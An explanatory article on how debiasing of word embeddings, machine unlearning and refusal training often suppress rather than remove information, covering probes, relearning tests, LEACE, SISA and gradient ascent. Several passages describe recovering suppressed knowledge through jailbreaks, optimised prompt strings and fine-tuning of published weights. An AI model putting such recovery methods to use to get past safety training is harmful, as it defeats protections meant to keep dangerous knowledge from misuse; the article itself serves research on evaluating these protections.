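# Suppression mistaken for removal: how fairness, privacy and AI safety research each found the same flaw

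## What is the difference between suppressing something in a model and removing it?

A machine learning model is a computer program made by fitting it to large numbers of examples instead of writing out rules by hand. It picks up whatever patterns the examples contain, including unwanted ones such as social prejudice, a private person's details or a recipe for a toxin. The obvious remedy is to train a new model on cleaner data, but for large models this is too expensive to do often, so researchers have tried to alter the finished model instead. In fairness, privacy and AI safety research, they believed that such a method had removed something, but later work showed that the method had mostly hidden it.

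The earliest case concerns gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, concluded that the methods meant to remove the bias had largely hidden it. The second case is machine unlearning, which tries to undo the effect of chosen training data or to erase chosen knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, reached a similar conclusion about facts that the methods had seemed to erase. The third case is the training that makes a chatbot decline dangerous requests. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, described further training of this general kind as adding a "wrapper" around abilities that it rarely changes.

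### Weights, internal states and the tools for examining them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They help determine the output the model gives for an input, according to the *Glossary* of NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency. A large language model has billions of them. Training feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the next word it predicts with the word that actually follows, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights hold a good deal of knowledge about the world, but it isn't stored one fact to a row, as in a database. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly locate a single piece of information among the weights and delete it.

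A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. The vectors between the input and the output are the model's internal states, which researchers also call hidden states, activations or representations. Internal states change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed once training ends.

A word embedding is much simpler. It gives each word a single fixed vector, learned so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. "Nurse" and "doctor" have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences. Other programs take these vectors as input, so any associations in the vectors can pass into a translation system or a tool that sorts job applications.

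Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, and anyone else with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model again for their own purposes.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal numbers to test whether some information can be read from them. To find out whether a model encodes verb tense, for instance, a researcher runs the model on several thousand sentences, records the vectors from one layer, trains the classifier to sort them into past and present, and then tests it on new sentences. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces perhaps the first studies of this kind to 2015, when researchers probed word embeddings for properties of grammar and meaning.

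### Three questions to ask after a removal

When a developer reports having removed some knowledge from a model, we can check whether it still shows in ordinary outputs, whether anyone can read it from the model's internal states, and whether the model relearns it faster than a model could learn it from scratch.

Checking outputs is the easiest and most common test. Bogen and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to prompt the model about the topic before and after the change, often with a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, and compare the answers. Word embeddings produce no text, so testers instead compare a numerical bias score computed from the vectors. Because a tester can only try a limited number of prompts, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) adds jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and questions in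 other languages. If one of these draws out the knowledge, that is evidence that it was never removed.

A language model's output can show no trace of information that its internal state still holds. The model's last step turns the final internal state into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In a vocabulary of two words, scores of 3 and 1 give the first word a probability of about 88%, and so do scores of 8 and 6. If a sensitive fact shifts the internal state in a direction that raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, even though the fact is still fully present in the internal state.

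*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions such as bell-shaped noise, that a model's internal state can hold information that its output barely reveals. The upper limit on what the output can reveal shrinks with the square of the last step's sensitivity to the direction that carries the information, while the lower limit on what the internal state holds does not depend on the last step. The theorem establishes only that such a gap can exist. Finding out whether a particular model has one requires a probe.

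Probes can mislead in both directions. A flexible probe may score highly by memorising its training examples, in which case the score reflects the probe more than the model. Belinkov describes a control for this, which is to scramble the labels and test how well the probe learns them. Even when a high score isn't due to memorisation, the model may not use the information the probe found. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent either, since, as Deeb and Roger point out, information can be in the weights without a simple probe of the internal states detecting it.

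In a relearning test, the tester fine-tunes the altered model a little and measures how fast the lost material returns. A capable model also learns new facts quickly, so the tester needs to compare that speed with the speed of a model that was never trained on the material. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a common test-bed for unlearning methods, includes such reference models and puts them through the same relearning as the altered ones. For knowledge from a large model's original training, a reference model seldom exists, because making one would mean repeating that training without the material.

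Deeb and Roger devised a test that does not need a comparison model that was never trained on the facts. They take facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and split them into two sets. They retrain the altered model on the first set and test it only on the second. Retraining cannot have taught the model the facts in the second set, so if its score on them rises well above chance, they were still in its weights.

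### A forgotten language

Young children adopted abroad into families that speak another language typically lose their first language altogether. Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017), in *Early development of abstract language knowledge*, studied 29 adults whom Dutch-speaking families had adopted from Korea at ages between three months and nearly six years, alongside 29 matched Dutch adults who had never learned Korean. The adoptees showed no sign of knowing Korean on two tests. On simple Korean childhood words they scored 46% and the others 48%, a difference well within chance. Before training, both groups were also equally bad at telling apart three Korean consonants that all sound like a "t" to Dutch speakers.

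Then both groups took thirteen short listening lessons over ten to twelve days. The adoptees improved faster, most clearly in the first half of the course, and their pronunciation also improved more. Those adopted before six months, who had never spoken Korean, gained as much as those adopted as toddlers or later.

Brain scans are a rough counterpart to the probe. Choi and colleagues cite a study of young people in Canada, adopted from China as infants and speaking only French, whose brains responded to Chinese tones much as those of Chinese–French bilinguals did. *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language* (Pierce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports that children with a similar history did as well as other French speakers on a memory task in French, but with a different pattern of brain activity. Scans like these show that early experience left a trace, but not what the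 trace contains, and they come from different adoptees than the Korean lessons did. Still, the answer to the question about ordinary performance was "no", while the answers to the other two were "yes".

The results of such tests depend on when learners are tested. Choi and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of students who had been learning Korean for about two years, in which adoptees were no better than the others at hearing its sounds. Traces of a lost language show in how quickly people relearn it at first, but may not show in the level they finally reach.

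Psychologists have measured memory by relearning since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much of a list he had retained by the share of the original study time he saved when relearning it. If a list took 20 minutes to learn at first and 12 minutes to relearn a month later, the saving is 40%. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, proved that this figure does not depend on how well the person first learned the list. Ebbinghaus compared a learner with his earlier self, but the comparison that applies to models is the one in the adoption studies, between people who once had the language and people who never did.

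### Two definitions

Something is suppressed in a model if it no longer shows up in ordinary use but someone with access to the model can still read it out or easily restore it. It is removed if recovering it is at least as hard as getting it from a model that never had it.

The comparison in the second definition matters because a model can often work out what it was never given. Bogen and colleagues use the example of a phone number, which a model trained without it may still produce because it has seen many other numbers. Removal, as defined here, has not failed in that case. (They use "removal" only for leaving data out before training a new model.) Deeb and Roger give a stricter definition for facts that nobody could guess. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the answer if the resulting weights would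 have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols, *I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the answer, *θ* the trained weights, *U* the unlearning method and *I* the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This definition fits a social bias less well, because a bias is not one fact with two possible values, and it is hard to say what an embedding that had never had the bias would look like.

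Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, place a middle level between suppression and what they call true forgetting, for changes that weaken the information inside the model without fully removing it. Suppression does harm when people rely on it as removal, but it may be enough for some purposes. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by whether their designers intended removal or only suppression. They suggest that filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression, while the law on personal data may demand removal. Shankar and colleagues disagree about harmful knowledge and call for true forgetting there. Much of the disagreement depends on who holds the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can watch for attempts to get around the suppression, but once it publishes them, others can restore the suppressed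 ability by fine-tuning the model in private.

### Three communities

Researchers on fairness in machine learning worried that programs would discriminate, for example by passing over a woman for a job or misjudging a defendant, because their data reflected an unequal society. After more than four years of workshops, they started their own conference, FAT*, at New York University's law school in 2018, with computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers on the programme. Its successor, ACM FAccT, still asks contributors to weigh technical fixes against legal requirements and the distribution of power. But much of the work on biased word embeddings, including *Lipstick on a Pig*, appeared at computational linguistics conferences.

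Research on unlearning began in privacy and computer security. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2015, Cao and Yang called for systems that would run as if the deleted data had never existed. The European Union's highest court had recently recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October 2014 Google had taken down 171,183 links under the ruling. Cao and Yang worked with models that depend on their data only through a few sums. Subtracting a person's contribution from each sum and recomputing the model removes it completely, much as one corrects an average. This method doesn't work for large language models. The EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers in this field worry about breaches of that right, though lawyers still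 dispute how far it applies to trained models. They publish at security conferences and the large machine-learning conferences.

AI safety researchers were the last to reach the problem, in about 2023. They feared misuse, above all that a language model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Developers already trained their models to refuse such requests, but jailbreaks kept getting past the refusals. Unlearning looked like a stronger protection because knowledge that is no longer in a model cannot be extracted from it. The problem is more pressing when a model's weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats resistance to later tampering as a core aim and acknowledges that there may be fundamental limits to how deeply any method applied after training can remove knowledge. Safety researchers, who often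 work at companies and non-profit institutes, publish at the same machine-learning conferences as the unlearning specialists, as well as in preprints and on online forums.

### Two claims to test

These three histories could be read as one story, in which researchers kept making the same mistake because nobody had told them about it. That reading would depend on two claims. The first is that the later findings were rediscoveries, meaning that each community reached a result already published elsewhere without drawing on it. The second is that this repetition shows a fault in how machine learning keeps its negative results, the findings that a method does not do what people believed it did.

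The claim that the three fields found the flaw separately needs different evidence from the claim that researchers failed to learn from earlier work. The first depends on who had read and cited whom, and on whether the three results are similar enough to count as one. Separate findings alone wouldn't prove the second, because a new kind of model may need its own test whatever happened with the old kind. Citations wouldn't disprove it either, since researchers can cite a warning and still use the kind of test it warned against. Proving it would require evidence that the earlier result, if researchers had taken it seriously, would have changed which methods they trusted or how they tested them.

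## What remained in word embeddings after gender bias was removed?

Word embeddings represent words as vectors, so subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same arithmetic on vectors learned from Google News articles produces the sexist analogy in its title, as well as "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that a search engine using such vectors might rank a computer science student called John above one called Mary even if their web pages were otherwise identical.

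### Subtracting the gender direction

Their remedy starts from ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". Subtracting one vector from the other in each pair gives ten difference vectors. These don't all point in exactly the same direction, partly because words have several uses ("man" is also a verb). The researchers therefore computed the direction that captures most of the variation among the ten. This first principal component is the gender direction *g*, a vector of length 1.

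The gender bias of a word *w* is its projection on that direction, *w*·*g*, computed by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. Word vectors here also have length 1, so the projection lies between −1 and 1, and a projection of zero means the word has no gender bias by this measure. Across 327 occupations, the projection averaged 0.08 in absolute value. The projections had some relation to public opinion, since occupations' positions between "she" and "he" correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped those occupations are.

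Words such as "mother" ought to keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to list 218 gender-specific words, and trained a classifier to extend the list to a vocabulary of three million. They treated every other word as neutral and subtracted its gender component:

*w*′ = *w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*

They then rescaled each vector to length 1. Finally, they adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both.

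Crowd workers judged 19% of 150 she–he analogies generated automatically from the original vectors to be stereotyped, compared with 6% after the change. The new vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse", and their scores on standard tests of word meaning stayed almost the same.

In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained new vectors instead of correcting old ones. They modified GloVe, a common method for learning embeddings from counts of how often words occur near each other. Their version, GN-GloVe, adds two penalties to the training objective. One pushes words that are male or female by definition towards opposite ends of the last coordinate. The other penalises a neutral word if its remaining coordinates have any projection on the gender direction. A user can then drop the last coordinate and keep the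 rest.

Both methods helped in practice. Zhao and colleagues tested a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. With ordinary vectors, it scored 76.2 on sentences where the pronoun fitted the stereotype of a profession and 46.0 when they swapped the pronoun, a gap of 30.2 points. GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate reduced the gap to 16.1 points, and the 2016 method to 15.7.

### Why the grouping survives

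A made-up example in three dimensions shows what the subtraction leaves behind. Let the first coordinate be the gender direction, with female on the negative side, and let the other two stand for everything else about how people use the words:

- nurse (−0.6, 0.8, 0)
- receptionist (−0.6, 0.768, 0.224)
- captain (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- engineer (0.6, 0.224, 0.768)

Debiasing sets the first coordinate of all four vectors to zero, so the measured bias falls from 0.6 to 0. The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

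| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| nurse–receptionist | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| captain–engineer | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| nurse–captain | −0.36 | 0 |
| nurse–engineer | −0.18 | 0.28 |
| receptionist–captain | −0.18 | 0.28 |
| receptionist–engineer | −0.02 | 0.54 |

Words associated with women have moved closer to words associated with men, but the vectors for nurse and receptionist still point in nearly the same direction, as do those for captain and engineer. Sorting the altered vectors into two groups by similarity would produce the same groups as before.

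Bolukbasi and colleagues knew of this problem and called it indirect bias. Their example was that "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". They measured indirect bias by removing the gender component from two words and calculating how much their similarity changed. By this measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, however, neutral words have no gender component left to remove, so the measure is zero for every pair of them, whatever grouping remains. Even before debiasing, it would attribute to gender only 1.5% of the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" in the example above. The researchers reported that "receptionist" had moved down the list of occupations closest to "softball", but acknowledged that the overall effect on indirect bias was hard to quantify.

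### Reading gender from the debiased vectors

Gonen and Goldberg observed that the 2016 researchers had mentioned indirect bias but had not measured it before and after debiasing or offered a way to deal with it. They compared each set of debiased vectors released by the two teams with a version that had not been debiased. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and labelled the rest as male-biased or female-biased by their projection in the original vectors.

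The first experiment used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters from their vectors alone, without gender labels. The second used 1,000 strongly biased words to train a classifier and 4,000 others to test it. Guessing would be about 50% accurate in either experiment. A further analysis correlated each word's original bias with the number of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours.

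| Test | 2016 method, before | 2016 method, after | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbour correlation, general vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

First names also kept their stereotyped associations in both sets of debiased vectors. Men's names were closer to words for careers, mathematics and science, and women's names to words for family and the arts, by more than chance would explain.

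"Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg thought this clustering mattered more than the analogies, which they called "party tricks". A program trained on past hiring decisions to sort job applications could learn to mark down applications containing a few stereotypically female words, then extend the penalty to words with similar embeddings, without using "he" or "she".

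These percentages do not measure how much prejudice was left, because they come from the most strongly gendered words, where recovery should be easiest, and because those words reflect topic as well as stereotype. Several of the male-biased words that Gonen and Goldberg list, such as "rookie", "teammates" and "knee surgery", are typical of sports reporting and would probably cluster together even in a society without gender stereotypes. But the results do show that the methods had suppressed the bias they targeted rather than removed it, since the old division into male and female words was still easy to recover from the vectors.

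### An adversary that was fooled

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, published a year earlier, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found a similar weakness in a method that does not depend on a gender direction. They trained a network to turn tweets into vectors and predict from each vector whether the tweet was happy or sad. The data contained equal numbers of tweets by Black and white authors, as estimated from language and location, and mood was unrelated to race. Even so, a separate classifier could identify the author's race from the vectors 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

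Adversarial training is meant to prevent this. While the main network learns its task, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict race from the vectors, and the main network adjusts its weights to make those predictions fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to around chance and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the main network and trained a new classifier, with exactly the same design as the adversary, on the same data. At a point where the adversary scored 49.0%, the new classifier scored 56.0%. On tweets not used in training, it scored 59.7%.

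The same thing happened with a different main task, or when the goal was to hide gender or age instead of race. Larger adversaries helped in some cases and hurt in others. Using five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race to 54.8%, but with ten the main network could no longer learn its task.

The method did remove some information, since 56.0% is well below 64.5%. The mistake was using the adversary's failure as the test. Training had adjusted the main network to make that particular adversary fail, and a newly trained one could detect information that the old one missed. The 2016 method had much the same problem, because its measure of bias was the quantity it set to zero. Elazar and Goldberg advised researchers to check such methods with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data, and noted that a recent paper on private text representations had reported only the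 adversary's score.

### Debiasing that makes a bias easier to find

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that debiasing a model can even make information about the bias easier to extract. They studied shortcuts that a model learns from flaws in its training data, rather than social biases. In one common task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In the usual training data, the second sentence often follows when all its words also appear in the first, so a model can score well by checking for shared words. It then fails on trap sentences, where the words match but the conclusion doesn't follow.

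Mendelson and Belinkov applied several debiasing methods to BERT, a widely used language model that turns text into vectors. These methods train a weak model to rely on the shortcut, then have the main model concentrate on the examples the weak model gets wrong. The researchers then used compression to measure how easily a probe could extract the shortcut from the debiased models. A list of which sentence pairs contain the shortcut can be sent in a shorter message if the receiver has the model's internal states and a probe that learns quickly from them. A compression of 3 means the message is a third of its normal length.

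For one shortcut, in which the second sentence is a run of words from the first, ordinary BERT got 6.5% of the trap sentences right, with a compression of 3.2. The most successful debiased version got 57.6% right, with a compression of 4.7. Compression also rose as the researchers strengthened one method step by step. In six of the seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, the shortcut tended to be easier to detect in the models that improved more, though each correlation rests on only six to eight models. Exceptions included two methods that improved BERT on a second dataset without raising compression.

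The increase may occur because a model has to recognise a shortcut to avoid relying on it. Mendelson and Belinkov say the increase is not necessarily bad, since a model that understands negation, for example, has to register the word "not". Their results show that better answers are no evidence that the information has gone, but not that debiasing made the models more biased in use. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) ran similar probes on three datasets and reported that every method except its own made biases easier to extract.

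### Removing one direction after another

Gonen and Goldberg also co-wrote the first of the main replies to their paper. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) argued that earlier methods had removed too few directions and had chosen them by intuition. Its alternative, iterative nullspace projection, finds the directions from data. (A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors to which it gives a score of zero.) The method trains a linear classifier to tell male-biased from female-biased words, removes the direction the classifier relies on from every vector, and repeats the process with a new classifier until no linear classifier succeeds. Removing ten directions found this way reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing the directions defined by ten hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he".

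In the four-word example, a classifier trained after the first subtraction could still separate nurse and receptionist, whose second coordinate is larger than their third, from captain and engineer, which have the reverse pattern. Removing that difference gives nurse and captain the same vector, (0, 0.4, 0.4), and receptionist and engineer the same vector too. This eliminates the gender grouping but also the distinction between a nurse and a captain. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the damage is much smaller. After 35 rounds of removal on GloVe vectors, agreement with human judgements of word similarity even improved on one standard test, from 0.373 to 0.489.

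The 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. The clusters no longer matched gender, and the associations with first names disappeared. Gonen and Goldberg's type of classifier, which can draw curved boundaries, also did no better than chance. But a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the correlation between a word's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues noted that some of this may be harmless, since "chemist" will have male-biased neighbours as long as it is close to other scientific jobs. They described the method as protection against linear classifiers only.

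Later researchers questioned whether so many rounds were necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection protected about as well against linear classifiers and disturbed the rest of the embedding less. Most of the repeated method's effects appeared after it had already achieved linear protection, so the extra rounds were unlikely to be removing subtler forms of bias. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tried to go beyond linear protection by using a neural network instead of a linear classifier to identify what to project away.

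### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) proves that if the average vector for women equals the average vector for men, and only then, no linear probe can predict gender with a lower average error than one that ignores the vector and always gives the same answer. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, so its average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector. If the two average vectors are equal, every linear probe therefore gives both groups the same average output. The proof covers all convex measures of error, including those normally used to train linear probes.

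The method makes the group averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average of all the vectors. *W* rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, *P* picks out the part that distinguishes the groups' averages, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, *P* covers only one direction. The formula resembles the 2016 subtraction, but it uses a direction computed from all the labelled examples instead of ten word pairs, and it accounts for correlations between coordinates.

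The researchers tested it on BERT's vectors for short biographies, each labelled with a gender and a profession. Afterwards, linear probes could predict gender no better than chance. Before the change, an existing classifier's success rate at recognising professions typically differed by 19.8 percentage points between women and men in the same profession. Afterwards the gap was 8.4 points, and overall accuracy had fallen only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the altered vectors, the gap rose again to 15.8 points.

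The theorem allows this because it concerns averages over the whole dataset. Suppose that on some coordinate female nurses and male engineers score 1, while male nurses and female engineers score −1. If the four groups are equally large, women and men both average zero, yet anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell their gender from the score. Ravfogel and colleagues had seen this problem in 2020, and in some experiments they trained each round's classifier on members of a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses the same problem for LEACE and sets a condition that must hold within each class of the task.

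A linear test can still distinguish two groups whose averages are equal because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes, a linear score can rank members of one group above members of the other. For example, if three women score 0, 0 and 3 and three men all score 1, both groups average 1, but a cut-off at 0.5 classifies five of the six correctly by gender.

The guarantee also does not cover non-linear probes. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking all of them without ruining the vectors is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose, because the information could be as hard to detect as an encrypted message. The method changes the vectors a model computes but not its weights, so anyone who has the weights can skip the erasure step.

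Still, linear erasure evidently removes information that language models rely on. The researchers used LEACE to erase information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several models. In one of them, LLaMA 7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions made no difference.

### Gender in language models since 2025

Researchers still use the gender direction. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, applied it to Spanish and French, where every noun has a grammatical gender. The Spanish word for moon (*luna*) is feminine and the word for sun (*sol*) is masculine, and a method designed for English would treat that as bias. They estimated a grammatical gender direction from nearly 6,000 inanimate nouns in each language, using the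 vectors that BERT-type models compute for a word in its sentence. They wanted to remove this direction while keeping the distinction between words such as *actor* and *actriz*. The simplest estimate, the difference between the average masculine and average feminine noun, worked better than directions taken from trained classifiers.

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used the compression measure to study how debiasing affects gender information inside BERT and similar models. They trained a probe to predict a person's gender from the model's vectors for that person's biography. In one version of BERT, debiasing after the original training improved the scores on all three tests of biased output, but compression in the last layer rose slightly, from 23.47 to 24.63. Mendelson and Belinkov had found the same combination with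 shortcuts.

Training on text with the gendered words replaced worked best. It cut compression in the last layer of a larger BERT from 23.08 to 11.98 when used during the original training, but only to 20.34 when used afterwards. These numbers measure information about gender rather than prejudice, since names and pronouns in a biography usually reveal its subject's gender. They suggest that such information is much harder to remove from a trained model than to keep from building up during training.

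When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned the models to predict occupations from the biographies, gender information in the last layers dropped sharply, even though they made no attempt at debiasing. They suspect that much of the bias in such systems arises in the classification layer that developers add on top. If so, a probe of the model's internal states could detect little gender information in a system that still treats women and men differently.

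## What remained in models after training data were unlearned?

Changing the training text kept gender information out of a model far better than correcting the finished model did. Researchers who study unlearning use a similar comparison to define success. A model that has unlearned some data should be like a model trained without them.

The demand for such models comes largely from privacy law. Under Article 17 of the EU's data protection law, as Ren and colleagues summarise it, people can have their personal data erased when a company no longer needs the data, when it processed them unlawfully, or when the person withdraws consent. A company can easily delete a row from a database, but undoing its effect on a neural network is hard because each training step starts from weights that all the earlier steps have shaped. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning*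 (2019) that a record used early in training therefore affects every later change to the weights. Cao and Yang's subtraction method of 2015 works only if the learning algorithm computes its sums in an order fixed in advance. A neural network's computation on each batch of data depends on everything it has computed so far, so a record has no separate contribution to subtract.

### The retrained reference

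The surest way to unlearn a forget set is to train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. Researchers judge every method that takes less computation against this retrained reference. But training involves chance, such as random starting weights and a random order of examples, so two retrainings on the same data give different models. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore require that training on a record and then unlearning it should produce every possible model with the same probability as training without the record.

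A looser version borrows its form from differential privacy, a mathematical theory that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. An unlearning method meets the (*ε*, *δ*) standard if, for every set *S* of possible models,

*P*[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) · *P*[*A*(*D*∖*F*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

and if the inequality also holds with the two probabilities swapped. Here *D* is the training data, *F* the forget set and *D*∖*F* the data that remain. *A* is the training algorithm, *U* the unlearning method and *P* the probability over all the random choices they make. The left side is the chance that the unlearned model belongs to *S*, and the right side starts from the chance that a retrained one does. The number *ε* limits how far the chances may differ in proportion, and *δ* allows a small fixed amount on top.

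Suppose *S* is the set of models that complete Ann's name with her phone number, and a retrained model has a 20% chance of being in it. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.01, the unlearned model's chance can be at most 23.1%. If both are zero, the two chances must be equal, which is Bourtoule and colleagues' definition.

The inequality must hold for every set of models, so it limits what any test could detect, including a probe or a relearning test. Nobody can check it directly for a large network, because that would require retraining the network a great many times. Some methods come with a proof that they satisfy it. They correct the weights in a single calculated step and add random noise to mask the remaining error, but Bourtoule and colleagues noted that this works only for simple models such as linear regression.

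### Retraining in pieces

Bourtoule and colleagues' own method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), still relies on retraining but reduces the computation it takes. It divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each without any exchange of information between models, and combines their predictions by vote. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the provider retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

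The provider also divides each shard into slices and adds them to the model's training one at a time. It saves the weights before adding each slice, so retraining can restart from the last save made before the deleted record was added. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, a single deletion could be 510 times faster than full retraining in the best case.

The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Eight requests chosen at random would affect six or seven of the 20 shards on average. For eight requests on a dataset of shopping records, the researchers reported that retraining was 4.63 times faster and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. For 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times faster. Accuracy fell by 19.45 points, even when an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the top five guesses,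 because each model had learned a difficult task from a small part of the data. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the loss to about two points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover that earlier data.

SISA is an exact method, meaning that the deleted record has no influence on the resulting model if the provider carries it out correctly. But the provider has to adopt SISA before training begins, so most later research has gone into approximate methods, which adjust the weights of a finished model to try to bring it close to the retrained reference.

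### Training in reverse

The best-known approximate method is gradient ascent. Suppose the forget set contains the sentence "The author of *Watermelon on the Moon* was born in 1988". The developer gives the model the words up to "in" and finds that it assigns "1988" a probability of 90%. Training measures error by the negative logarithm of this probability, here 0.105. A standard calculation then shows, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. Ordinary training moves every weight in the direction that lowers the error, while gradient ascent moves it in the direction that raises it. After enough repetitions, the probability of "1988" may be down to 1% and the error up to 4.6. In symbols, the method minimises

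*L* = E[log *π*(*y* | *x*)]

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the continuation in the forget set, *π*(*y* | *x*) the probability the model gives it, and E the average over the forget set.

This quantity has no lower limit, since the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. If the developer doesn't stop in time, the model can no longer write coherently. Developers therefore usually add a second term that penalises changes on a retain set, a sample of data the model should still handle normally. Another variant, negative preference optimisation, pushes the probability down less strongly as it falls. Even with a retain set, the output can be incoherent. One model unlearned in this way answered questions about invented authors by repeating the word "Literature" 200 times.

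A more basic problem is that the formula rewards only a low probability for the right answer after a particular prompt. A model that had never seen the sentence might achieve this, but so would the original model if it were adjusted slightly to spoil its answer whenever the prompt mentions *Watermelon on the Moon*. The formula favours neither solution, and spoiling the answer usually requires much less change to the weights than removing what the model learned from the sentence.

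Ren and colleagues describe evidence that gradient ascent suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. Researchers compared a model's internal states for questions about invented authors that it had unlearned, was supposed to retain, or had never seen. All three sets of questions came from the same source and started out with similar internal states. After unlearning, the states for the retained and never-seen questions were still close together, but those for the unlearned questions formed a separate cluster far away. Real forgetting should have moved them towards the never-seen questions. When a prompt combined an unlearned question with an ordinary one, the model also failed at the ordinary one, as if the unlearned topic had become a signal to stop answering.

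Some prompts could also bring back the suppressed answers. In some cases part of the original question was enough, and in another study researchers recovered 54% of the unlearned knowledge by adding computer-optimised strings of text to the prompts. Such attacks need controls, because work cited by Ren and colleagues shows that the strongest kind, which adjusts the input vectors directly, can make a model produce facts it has never seen.

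### Relearning times in 2019

The distinction between suppression and removal appeared early in this field. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) imagine a program for reading handwritten digits that no longer gives "9" as an answer. They ask how anyone could rule out that it still contains information about the digit and "just suppresses it in the output". *Lipstick on a Pig*, published the same year, raises a similar doubt about word embeddings.

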